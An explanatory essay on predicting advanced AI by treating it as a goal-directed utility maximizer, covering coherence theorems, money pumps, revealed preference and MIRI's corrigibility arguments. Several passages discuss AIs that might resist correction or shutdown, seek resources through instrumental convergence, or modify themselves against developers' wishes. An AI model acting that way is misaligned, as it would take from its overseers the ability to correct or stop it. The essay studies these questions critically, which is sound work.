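# Predicting advanced AI behavior by modeling it as a goal-directed maximizer

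## What does it mean to predict an AI by treating it as a maximizer?

Under the maximizer model, a forecaster expects an agent to take whichever available action best serves its goals, given what it believes. Economists have treated shoppers as maximizers since the nineteenth century, and political scientists have since applied the model to voters, legislators and governments. People who worry about advanced AI apply it to machines that nobody has built yet, because it seems to let them predict a machine's behavior without knowing how the machine works inside.

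People disagree about whether the method deserves that trust. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* appeared on September 30, 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The post reprinted arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be lethal. A "corrigible" AI lets people correct it. MIRI argues that this property gets harder to instill as systems get smarter, because an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it doesn't let others change that goal.

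Several commenters criticized the underlying theory. When one doubted that it was good enough to build on, a defender replied that it had made "tons of accurate predictions in game theory and microeconomics". The defender was then asked whether that was true and challenged to name three.

The request is fair, and meeting it means looking mostly outside AI, at fields where researchers have had decades to compare the model with behavior. One participant in the thread wrote that people should rely on the theory only if they think its predictive record is good, and that the lack of a better theory is no reason to rely on it. Another objected to a defender's comparison with Newton's theory of gravity, which is useful despite known gaps. This commenter argued that Newton's theory is accurate in nearly every everyday setting and physicists can prove where it fails, whereas people and animals depart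 from utility maximization all the time and nobody has a simple rule for when the model applies.

### The model in numbers

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The number need not measure money or pleasure, and the preferences need not be selfish. Someone can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, and a utility function can record that too. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

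EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is how likely the agent thinks outcome *o* is if it takes action *a*, and U(o) is that outcome's utility. The prediction is that the agent will take the action with the highest total.

Suppose someone can have £40 for certain or toss a fair coin for £100 or nothing. If utility equals the amount of money, the sure sum scores 40 and the toss scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the model predicts that the person will choose the toss. But Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that extra money matters less to a person who already has a lot. A utility equal to the square root of the money has that property. The sure £40 then scores about 6.3 and the toss scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the model predicts that the person will take the sure sum, even though the options and odds are the same.

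John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the model its best-known mathematical footing in 1944. They considered an agent choosing among lotteries, meaning options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities. If the agent's preferences obey certain conditions, they proved, then there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out four such conditions:

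- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if it ranks B between A and C, it will give up B for a gamble on A or C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

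This sort of consistency among choices is usually called coherence. The resulting utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The theorem is mathematics, so no observation could refute it, but it doesn't establish that any person, company or machine meets its four conditions. The usual reason to expect that an AI would meet them comes from money-pump arguments, which are meant to show that a clever trader could take all the money from an agent that violates the conditions.

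### Calculating, or only looking that way

"This system maximizes expected utility" can be a claim about how the system works internally or only about how it behaves. Read literally, it means that the system stores probabilities and utilities, multiplies them, and picks the action with the highest total. A chess program that scores the positions it can reach and plays toward the best one comes fairly close to this. The weaker, as-if reading means only that the system's choices look as though it had done this calculation.

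The theorem supports at most the as-if reading. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that an agent may fit the description of an expected utility maximizer without having a utility function in any real sense. The same agent will also fit rival descriptions, in which its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and it does not maximize expected utility.

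Bales adopts the as-if reading and holds that, for prediction, it doesn't matter whether an AI actually does the maximizing calculation or only behaves as if it does. That seems right if the as-if claim covers every choice one wants to predict. In practice, a forecaster sees only some of an agent's choices and has to guess at the rest, so it matters how the agent makes them. A system that really does the calculation will also do it in new situations, while a set of habits that resembled maximizing in the observed cases may not resemble it elsewhere. Bales allows for this when he suggests that a trained AI might approximate a maximizer mainly in environments like the ones it trained in.

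### Goals, beliefs and options

Assuming that a person is a maximizer is not enough to predict whether they will take an umbrella on a long walk. The forecaster also has to specify what the person wants, what they believe about the weather, and what their options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which walking dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. The chance of rain is 60 percent. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the model predicts that the person will take the umbrella.

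If the walker thinks the chance of rain is 40 percent, leaving the umbrella scores 6, and the prediction flips to leaving it. The prediction also flips if the chance of rain stays at 60 percent but the utilities are 4 for taking the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella then scores 4, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, so a forecaster who knew that order could still get the choice wrong. And if the forecaster forgot about a bus, the walker may take that instead.

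Each of these entries is an auxiliary assumption that the forecaster must add to the model before it predicts anything definite. When a forecast fails, the fault may lie in one of these assumptions rather than in the idea that the agent maximizes. This possibility is the basis for the charge that the model is unfalsifiable.

Bales points out that the expected-utility argument was attractive because it seemed to allow predictions from very little knowledge. But the argument becomes informative only once somebody limits which utilities and probabilities an AI could have, and that takes substantive knowledge about AI. He suggests that this knowledge could come from current training techniques, if future systems descend from them, and from general considerations, such as a tendency of successful agents toward simple goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues,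 2024) is less hopeful and judges that expected-utility analyses are only weakly informative about what AI systems will do.

Forecasters usually add an assumption about mistakes. No real agent picks the best action every time, so AI researchers often use a softened version of the model, called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are only more probable. One number sets how strict the agent is. At zero it chooses at random, and as the number grows it approaches a perfect maximizer. With the first set of umbrella utilities, 5 and 4, a strictness of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of taking the umbrella, and a strictness of 5 gives more than 99 percent. This version allows for mistakes, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors aren't random noise. For instance, people misjudge very small and very large probabilities in consistent directions and weigh losses more heavily than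 gains, so a model that treats these errors as noise will keep erring in the same direction.

### The chess engine whose moves nobody can foresee

A forecaster can use the maximizer model to predict an action, an outcome, or only a general pattern of behavior. An outcome can be predictable even when the actions leading to it are not. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a former website that explained ideas in AI alignment, explains that Deep Blue's programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its exact moves when they built a program that played better than they did. They could still expect it to win. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a program gets stronger, an observer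 grows surer of the result and less sure of the next move.

A forecast that a maximizer will achieve its goal can be tested even when its individual actions can't be predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), considers the doubt that such a forecast has little content, using the example of Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. An amateur trying to guess the next move can only name the best move the amateur can see, so the guess is the same whichever player is moving. The belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only the forecast of the result, and a draw or a loss would count against it.

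Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer makes the same forecast for each program's next move but gives Deep Blue a better chance of winning the game. When Deep Blue plays a move the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found a strong move that the observer missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The assumption that Deep Blue chooses moves for their chance of winning therefore helps the observer predict the result in a way that the move probabilities alone do not.

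To predict an AI this way, a forecaster must know its goal and trust that it is capable enough to reach it. Yudkowsky describes a passenger in a strange city whose friend is driving to the airport. The passenger can't say which way the car will turn at any junction but can be confident of where it will end up, given knowledge of where the friend wants to go and trust in the friend's driving and knowledge of the city. The thing predicted doesn't need any special intelligence. One commenter on the essay compared this to a thermostat set to 20°C, which makes a room's temperature predictable even though nobody can say when the heating will come on.

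The model is easier to apply in both examples because the forecaster knows the goal. Deep Blue's makers gave it its goal. An advanced AI's goals may be unknown, and then the forecaster has only patterns to work with. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. An engineer might recognize superconducting cables as an efficient way to move power without knowing what the power was for. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and continued operation, is a forecast of this type. It requires the least knowledge of the agent, but it is also the hardest to score because it doesn't specify how much resource-gathering to expect, from which systems, or by when.

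### What counts as a successful prediction

Suppose a person says that the earlier coin toss for £100 or nothing is worth exactly £25 to her. The square-root utility function matches her answer perfectly, since the toss has an expected utility of ½ × √100 = 5, and √25 = 5. This agreement with the data used to choose the function is called in-sample fit. Here it is no evidence for the function, because the modeler could have matched any other answer between £0 and £100 by choosing a different power of the money.

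The modeler then tests the function on a new gamble, say a toss for £64 or £16. Its square-root score is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, the same as for a sure £36. If the modeler commits to £36 before asking her, the prediction is out-of-sample, meaning that it is tested on data that played no part in building or fitting the model. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the standard procedure on a larger scale. Researchers split their data into a training set for fitting the model and a test set that they keep aside until the end. A flexible model can overfit, which means that it memorizes quirks of the training set and then does badly on the test set.

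Liang adds that economic models with only a few adjustable numbers don't strictly need this precaution. That holds when the formula is fixed in advance, but a forecaster who can also wait to see the behavior before deciding what the agent wanted has far more freedom than those few numbers give.

Even a good out-of-sample prediction should be compared with a baseline, a simple rival method that a model must outperform to justify its extra assumptions. For the new gamble, an obvious baseline is the average payoff, £40. If she says £37, the model misses by £1 and the baseline by £3. If she says £40, the baseline predicts better than the utility model. Liang reports a measure called completeness, which also accounts for behavior that nobody could predict. Suppose that over many gambles the average error is £1 for the model and £3 for the baseline, and that her answers vary enough for even the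 best possible rule to miss by 50p on average. The model then reduces the baseline's error by £2 out of a possible £2.50, a completeness of 80 percent.

A harder test is whether a model transfers, meaning that it predicts behavior in a different kind of situation from the one it was fitted to. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared economic models of risky choice with two popular machine-learning algorithms on this test, and the economic models transferred more reliably. This is some evidence for models with some theory in them, although every choice in the study involved lotteries with two prizes.

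Forecasts about advanced AI have to extrapolate much further. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints passages in which MIRI argues that an AI too weak to overpower anyone operates under different conditions from one that could, so tests on the weaker AI can't settle how the stronger one will act. MIRI offers this as a warning to AI developers, but it applies equally to anyone testing MIRI's own theory on today's systems.

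### Rational choice theory and the difficulty of politics

Rational choice theory is the family of social-science theories that explain behavior as the best means to an agent's ends, given its beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call its central assumption "wildly successful" for a theoretical presupposition. It underlies modern economics and has spread into sociology, law and cognitive science. The standard form of the theory uses revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose rather than what they say they prefer.

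Treating agents as maximizers is harder in politics than in a lottery experiment, where the researcher sets the prizes and the odds and has few auxiliary assumptions to guess at. A legislator may want re-election, a particular policy or the good opinion of her party, and no price shows how much of one she would give up for another. A voter has little reason to calculate, because a single ballot hardly ever decides an election and he loses almost nothing by choosing badly. Many political agents are also groups, which can fail the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem even when every member meets them. Bales gives the example of a three-person company board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences are cyclic, even though each member's can be transitive. A country's preferences can cycle in the same way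 as one government replaces another.

Forecasters of advanced AI would also face goals that are hard to observe and situations with no close precedent. Political scientists have long argued publicly about how well the theory predicts, so its critics have already done much of the searching for its failures.

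## Why expect an advanced AI to act like a maximizer?

There are two main arguments. One is that others could cheat an agent out of its resources if it didn't act like a maximizer, so a capable agent would come to act like one. The other is that companies train AIs to succeed at hard tasks, and AIs are more likely to succeed if they pursue goals persistently.

### The exploitation argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the first argument in papers of 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky has become its best-known defender. It runs as follows:

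1. If an agent's choices aren't coherent, someone can lead it through a series of trades, each of which it accepts willingly, to a sure loss.
2. A sufficiently capable agent won't let this happen.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximized expected utility.

The simplest case of step 1 is an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose it owns a clock. It would rather have a violin than the clock, a painting than the violin, and the clock than the painting, and it would pay £1 for each of these swaps. After a trader makes all three swaps with it in that order, the agent has its clock back and is £3 poorer, and the trader can start again. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to give the violin a higher number than the clock, the painting a higher number than the violin, and the clock a higher number than the painting.

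An agent that knows about all three offers in advance can escape this version. It knows that once it has the painting it will pay for the clock, so accepting the painting means ending up with the clock and £3 less. It prefers the violin, so it buys the violin and stops. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), therefore looks for pumps that work even on such agents. He finds compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

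### An agent that can't rank everything

Critics attack completeness more than any other condition. An agent violates it if, for some pair of options, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

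The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), explains how to tell such a gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album probably still can't choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg. The agent doesn't prefer the egg, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg back for the album and a $1 fee. The agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar either, so it may accept again. If it does, it has paid a dollar for an egg it could have kept for free.

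But its preferences don't force it to accept both trades. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg for the album, it refuses to pay a dollar to trade back, so it keeps the album and loses no money. Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones.

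No utility function describes this agent. Such a function would have to assign the same number to the egg and the album, and the same number to the album and the egg less a dollar, but a higher number to the egg than to the egg less a dollar. The agent is also harder to forecast than a maximizer, because whether it will trade the album for the egg less a dollar depends on whether it once turned down the egg. A forecaster therefore needs to know the agent's history as well as its preferences and current options.

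### Do the theorems prove what people cite them for?

Defenders of the exploitation argument have often written that "coherence theorems" establish step 1. Thornley reviewed the theorems they cite and concluded that none does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can describe and does not concern losing money. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that unless a policy maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities, another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions also assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can escape those too.

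The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments with a theorem that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and cannot be money-pumped, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that an agent without cyclic preferences may still be far from a maximizer. Shah had already noted that an agent with a price for every swap has complete preferences by construction. They agreed on the mathematics but disagreed on whether earlier writers had made an error or only left an assumption unstated. Shah also holds that these theorems alone cannot establish AI risk, because the argument must also show that the AI will have goals.

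Yudkowsky replied that nobody can money-pump a rock, because a rock wants nothing. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, that nobody can describe as a maximizer, and that doesn't throw away things it wants. Thornley offered an agent like the one above, and said it could be as powerful as Yudkowsky liked. Another commenter objected that an agent with one gap is almost a maximizer. Thornley agreed, but said that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many may behave quite differently from a maximizer.

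He also made two concessions. He thought developers who simply look for the most powerful agent they can build could well get something close to a maximizer, though he denies that money pumps would later turn a powerful agent with gaps in its preferences into one. He also became less sure that an advanced AI would know in advance what trades people will offer it. A trader can money-pump some agents that violate transitivity if they lack that knowledge.

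*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences over a rich enough set of options must give up either the independence condition or another plausible principle. This principle says that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. Violating it would be odd, but it wouldn't guarantee a loss. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes being hard to exploit from never passing up free gains. One speaker argues that competition weeds out systems that others can exploit, but that there is no equally strong reason for it to weed out those that miss opportunities. The other expects that an AI powerful enough to matter won't miss them.

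### Bales on the costs of coherence

Bales rejects step 1 for a different reason: nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome, however small its probability. The penny buys a reduction in a risk the agent cares about, so it isn't a sure loss, though it may look foolish. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to some kinds of suffering might behave this way.

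His case against step 2 matters more for prediction. An AI benefits from being immune to money pumps only if someone is likely to try one, and that person would have to know its preferences and control the goods. People mostly exploit each other in other ways, such as fraud, threats and better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against those. Making an AI immune also takes effort that developers could put into something else, such as making it better at finance. Exact maximization over a detailed description of the world would take an impractical amount of computation.

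Even an AI that designs its own successor might not want the successor to be coherent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences would have to lack at least one of these preferences. It might instead prefer A to C and give up resources to trade C for A, which the first AI would consider a change for the worse.

Nor would the argument's conclusion predict much by itself, Bales adds, because some utility function fits any behavior whatever.

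He thinks a weaker claim survives, that making AIs competent will push them closer to maximizing than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often face and those where someone is likely to exploit them. Evidence from language models gives this some support. The economist Isaiah Andrews, in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), cites one study that found them vulnerable to money pumps and another in which models that did more reasoning complied better with the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. These results also count against a strong version of step 2, since companies evidently build and sell useful AIs that a trader could exploit.

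One reply to Bales is that the effort and computation involved might matter less to a much more capable AI, which would have more of both to spare. In the 2025 comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one participant suggested that a very capable AI would tend to modify itself to avoid money pumps whether or not its developers wanted it to. Another answered that developers could probably train against this and would have good reason to. An AI with complete preferences has a preference about everything, so one asked to code a website might also try to solve the Israel–Palestine conflict.

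### Does training select for goal pursuit?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, made a second argument, which doesn't need money pumps, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and at more length on the book's website. *Resources for Chapter 3* defines wanting by behavior, counting an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything.

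*The Road to Wanting* explains why evolution kept producing animals that behave like this. A more flexible method overcomes more obstacles, so any process that selects for success will tend to favor even small amounts of flexibility. A thermostat keeps a house warm, but if its thermometer sticks at a low reading, it will run the heater indefinitely. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied a wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When he moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he reported getting her to do this forty times. A wasp from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Similarly, a driver who has memorized a list of turns can make only that trip, while one who has learned the street map can plan others.

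The website applies this to AI in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*. Perhaps an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease through a few simple drug discoveries, but curing aging seems more likely to need an AI that works out what it has to learn, runs its own experiments and keeps going after setbacks. Companies want AIs that can solve problems this hard, so they will train their AIs to be more driven.

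An AI trained in this way won't necessarily want what its developers rewarded. Soares argued this earlier in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, using the example of human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants used to lead to descendants, but birth control now lets people pursue them without having children.

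This is a better argument than the one from exploitation, because companies do train AIs to finish difficult tasks, whereas few AIs face a trader who could exploit them. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because an AI can pursue a task persistently without having one utility function that covers everything it might do. Deep Blue played relentlessly to win, but it considered only legal chess moves and had no preferences about anything else. Developers can also score an AI on how it does a task, for example by penalizing lies, so that success in training depends on its methods as well as the outcome.

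### Formal work that starts with maximizers

The website's argument that a driven AI would also resist correction rests partly on formal research. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"* reports that simple definitions of corrigible behavior run into problems even in toy models. Several commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that MIRI's main paper on corrigibility considers only agents that maximize expected utility. The researcher Jan Kulveit called this approach a dead end. He thinks a toy problem that assumes a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent with separate goals and beliefs is bound to be somewhere between confusing and unsolvable. A critic in the thread also suggested that one reason evolution hasn't turned animals into maximizers is that computation takes a lot of resources.

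Raemon, who posted the piece and had worked on the website, recalled a paragraph about the technical intuitions that MIRI's researchers gained from trying and failing to solve the problem. It said these intuitions were the real reason the researchers were strongly confident that the problem is hard. The intuitions may be good evidence about how a maximizer would respond to correction, but they can't show that training will produce one, because the researchers assumed a maximizer from the start.

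A defender in the thread replied that the toy problem may still be close enough to reality for its lessons to apply. Another asked critics to describe a very intelligent AI that isn't a maximizer and whose goals people can safely change with a button. Someone pointed to Thornley's work on incomplete preferences, which proposes building an AI that won't give up anything to influence when people shut it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI needs incomplete preferences of this kind. But the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. If that's true of AIs with incomplete preferences, commercial competition would favor AIs with complete ones, and the exploitation argument's conclusion might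 come true for a different reason.

### Knowing the form of an AI's preferences

If either argument fully succeeded, it would establish that an AI's preferences have a certain form. A forecaster who saw a coherent AI choose A over B and B over C could then predict that it would choose A over C. But two perfectly coherent AIs can have opposite preferences. Both could maximize expected utility even if one gave its highest utility to obeying a request to shut down and the other to staying on.

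Thorstad makes a similar point about instrumental convergence. Staying in operation would help an AI achieve most goals, taken one at a time. But an AI may have many goals, and one of them could be to respect what people want. Whether it resists shutdown then depends on its goals and how much weight it gives to each, and neither follows from the fact that it maximizes. The mathematician Lionel Levine, in *Math for AI safety* (2026), gives the simpler example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal.

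## Could any behavior count against the model?

Any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function. An observer can wait until an agent has finished acting, then assign a utility of 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other history. The agent has then achieved the highest utility available, so it counts as a maximizer. This is true of a rock that lies in a field all day, a chess program that gives away its queen for nothing, and an AI that shuts down whenever someone asks.

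Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), made this point about AI with a slightly different function. Suppose an observer knows an AI's whole policy, meaning what it would do after any possible history. The observer can then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The AI maximizes U because it earns 1 at every step and no other policy can earn more. A system that pursues nothing also maximizes some utility function, so coherence arguments can't show that a very intelligent AI must pursue goals. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) illustrates this with a creature that only twitches, although Grace disagrees with Shah about what follows.

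Shah explains that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still constrains preferences because most of its conditions concern lotteries. But an observer watching an agent in a world without chance sees only one history and no lotteries. The theorem then requires only that the agent's preferences among histories be transitive, and the observer can always find transitive preferences that fit the behavior by ranking the actual history first.

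### Observable payoffs and hidden utilities

Social scientists encountered this problem long before anyone applied the model to AI. In *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, Hodgson (2012) distinguishes two claims that economists often conflate. One is that people maximize their payoffs, meaning explicit rewards that a researcher can observe, usually money. The other is that people maximize their utility.

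The claim about payoffs is testable. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about the payoff will accept even the smallest positive offer, and a proposer who expects this will offer no more. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in many cultures and found that players rarely reached this outcome. Their play varied by culture, and they seemed to care about fairness, honor and custom.

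Hodgson concludes that experiments have refuted payoff maximization. Some economists still defend it as an approximation that holds when the rewards are large enough and players have had long enough to learn the game. Experiments could refute this narrower claim too.

No experiment of this kind can refute utility maximization, because nobody can observe utility. A player who turns down £1 may care more about fairness than about £1. Some people prefer $10 for certain to a 2 percent chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. Hodgson points out that the model can explain this choice by a dislike of risk. It can also do so by setting utility equal to the square root of the money. A diner who chooses steak over fish one day and fish over steak another may have seen a television report about mad cow disease in between.

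A defender of the model can explain away even circular preferences. Suppose someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The Z in the second choice came at a different time from the Z in the third, so the defender can treat them as different options, Z1 and Z2, and the preferences no longer form a circle. Hodgson argues that because something in the surroundings always changes, no choices could establish that a person's preferences are inconsistent.

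Hodgson argues that no observation could show that people aren't maximizing utility. He thinks the theory could still be false, because people might not be maximizing anything. He also thinks an unfalsifiable theory can be useful, but he objects to crediting this one with results that come from other assumptions. The economist Gary Becker said that his rationality assumptions generated many testable predictions about human behavior. Hodgson answers that all of those predictions depended on assumptions Becker had added.

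Hodgson is right about the bare claim. But a researcher can assume that Z1 and Z2 are the same for practical purposes, and can often defend that assumption without looking at the choices, for instance by offering the options minutes apart and in random order. The theory and the assumption can then be tested together. If their joint prediction fails, a defender of the theory can still blame the assumption, but has to give up a claim that seemed reasonable beforehand.

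### Limiting what utility can depend on

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo works through the same difficulty for advanced AI. He considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the agent could have stayed where it was, and its utility depends only on world-states (snapshots of the world at one moment), then no fixed assignment of utilities to the three cities explains why it paid $150 to end up where it started. But if its utility can depend on world-trajectories (the entire course of events), perhaps it just likes round trips. Ngo concludes that no set of observed choices could be incoherent if utility can depend on trajectories.

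A forecaster can get a testable model by assuming that utility depends only on states. But no theorem requires this, and Ngo shows that it excludes some reasonable preferences. An author may want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment isn't enough to settle whether she succeeded, since the records may be lost or false. A musician who wants to play a whole song isn't satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of the rest. Ngo thinks almost everyone cares to some extent about how things come about as well as where they end up.

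The restriction is also weaker than it looks. The traveler never returns to quite the same state, because it is now older and remembers the trip. Ngo's two San Franciscos correspond to Hodgson's Z1 and Z2. The theorems don't specify which differences between states count, so someone has to decide. Ngo proposed that people stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and instead discuss how goal-directed an agent is, which he admits is a subjective judgment. He later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the argument in broad terms.

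*A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, restricts the model further by assuming a world without chance and an agent that cares only about the state at one final time. Even then, any behavior is optimal if the agent values every final state equally. A forecaster therefore has to assume something about which outcomes the agent prefers, as well as what its utility depends on.

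For AI, that assumption could come from training. A developer who rewards an AI for the outcome it reaches and penalizes it for the resources it uses will tend to train out wasteful round trips. This is an empirical claim about how companies build AIs, and it helps with prediction because it could be wrong about a particular AI.

### Two purchases that no utility function fits

Economists who study shopping usually assume that a shopper's utility depends only on how much of each good they get, that the utility function doesn't change between purchases, and that more is better. Under these assumptions, two purchases can be enough to refute the model.

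Suppose apples cost £1 each and pears £2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. Later, apples cost £2 and pears £1, and the same shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

| Prices of apples and pears | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) |
|---|---|---|
| £1 and £2 | £10, bought | £8 |
| £2 and £1 | £8 | £10, bought |

On the first occasion the shopper could have bought (4,2) and had £2 left for more fruit, so choosing (2,4) means preferring it to (4,2). On the second occasion the shopper could have bought (2,4) and had £2 left, so choosing (4,2) means preferring it to (2,4). No increasing utility function fits both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other. The shopper bought each bundle when it was more expensive, and could have bought the same two bundles for £16 instead of £20 by buying them in the opposite order.

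The general test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A shopper who buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more reveals a preference for A over B, and these preferences can form chains across many purchases. The shopper fails GARP if a chain leads from A to B but the shopper bought B when A was strictly cheaper.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this test catches everything. As Andrews states the theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase optimal. Concave means roughly that the shopper never prefers extremes to mixtures. Afriat also showed that such a function exists exactly when one can find a utility number *u* for each purchase and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

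u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of purchase *t* − amount spent on purchase *t*).

For the purchases above, the first inequality requires u(4,2) − u(2,4) to be at most λ × (8 − 10), which is negative because λ is positive. The second inequality is the same with the bundles reversed and its own positive λ. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, so no solution exists.

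A shopper who fails may have made a small slip or be choosing almost at random. Afriat's efficiency index measures how far the purchases are from passing. To compute it, a researcher counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it costs no more than some fraction of what the shopper spent, then finds the largest fraction at which the purchases pass. Here each rejected bundle cost £8 out of £10, so the index is 0.8. Consistent purchases score 1, but Andrews warns that some inconsistent ones do too, when a rejected bundle would have cost exactly the whole budget. He also describes other indices based on how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. Here a trader could buy each bundle for £8 at the other occasion's prices and sell it to the shopper for £10, making £4 in all.

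Now suppose the shopper had bought (6,2) on the first occasion and (2,6) on the second. Each time, the chosen bundle cost £10 and the other would have cost £14, so neither purchase reveals a preference between them, and the shopper passes the test. The purchases fit the utility function (apples + 2) × (pears + 2), for example, because each bundle gives the highest value the shopper could afford on that occasion.

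### When passing means little

Passing shows that some utility function fits the purchases, but reveals little about which one. Suppose that on the next trip, the shopper who passed has £10 to spend, and apples and pears both cost £1. The function above predicts 5 of each. But if the forecaster knows only that some increasing utility function fits, the shopper could split the £10 in any way except spending it all on one kind of fruit.

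Passing may also have been easy. The power of a test is the chance that someone who doesn't fit the theory fails it. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) cites Stephen Bronars, who measured the power of a GARP test in 1987 by running it on simulated choices. At the two pairs of prices above, a shopper who spends £10 each time and is equally likely to choose any split of the money fails only by spending less than a third of the budget on the cheaper fruit both times. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11 percent, so someone choosing at random passes eight times out of nine. If prices stayed the same and only the budget doubled, nobody who spent the whole budget could fail.

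A test of whether choices are consistent gives inconsistent choosers more chances to fail when it includes more purchases at more varied prices. Researchers should therefore compare a passing score with what random choices would score on the same test, including when a language model makes the purchases.

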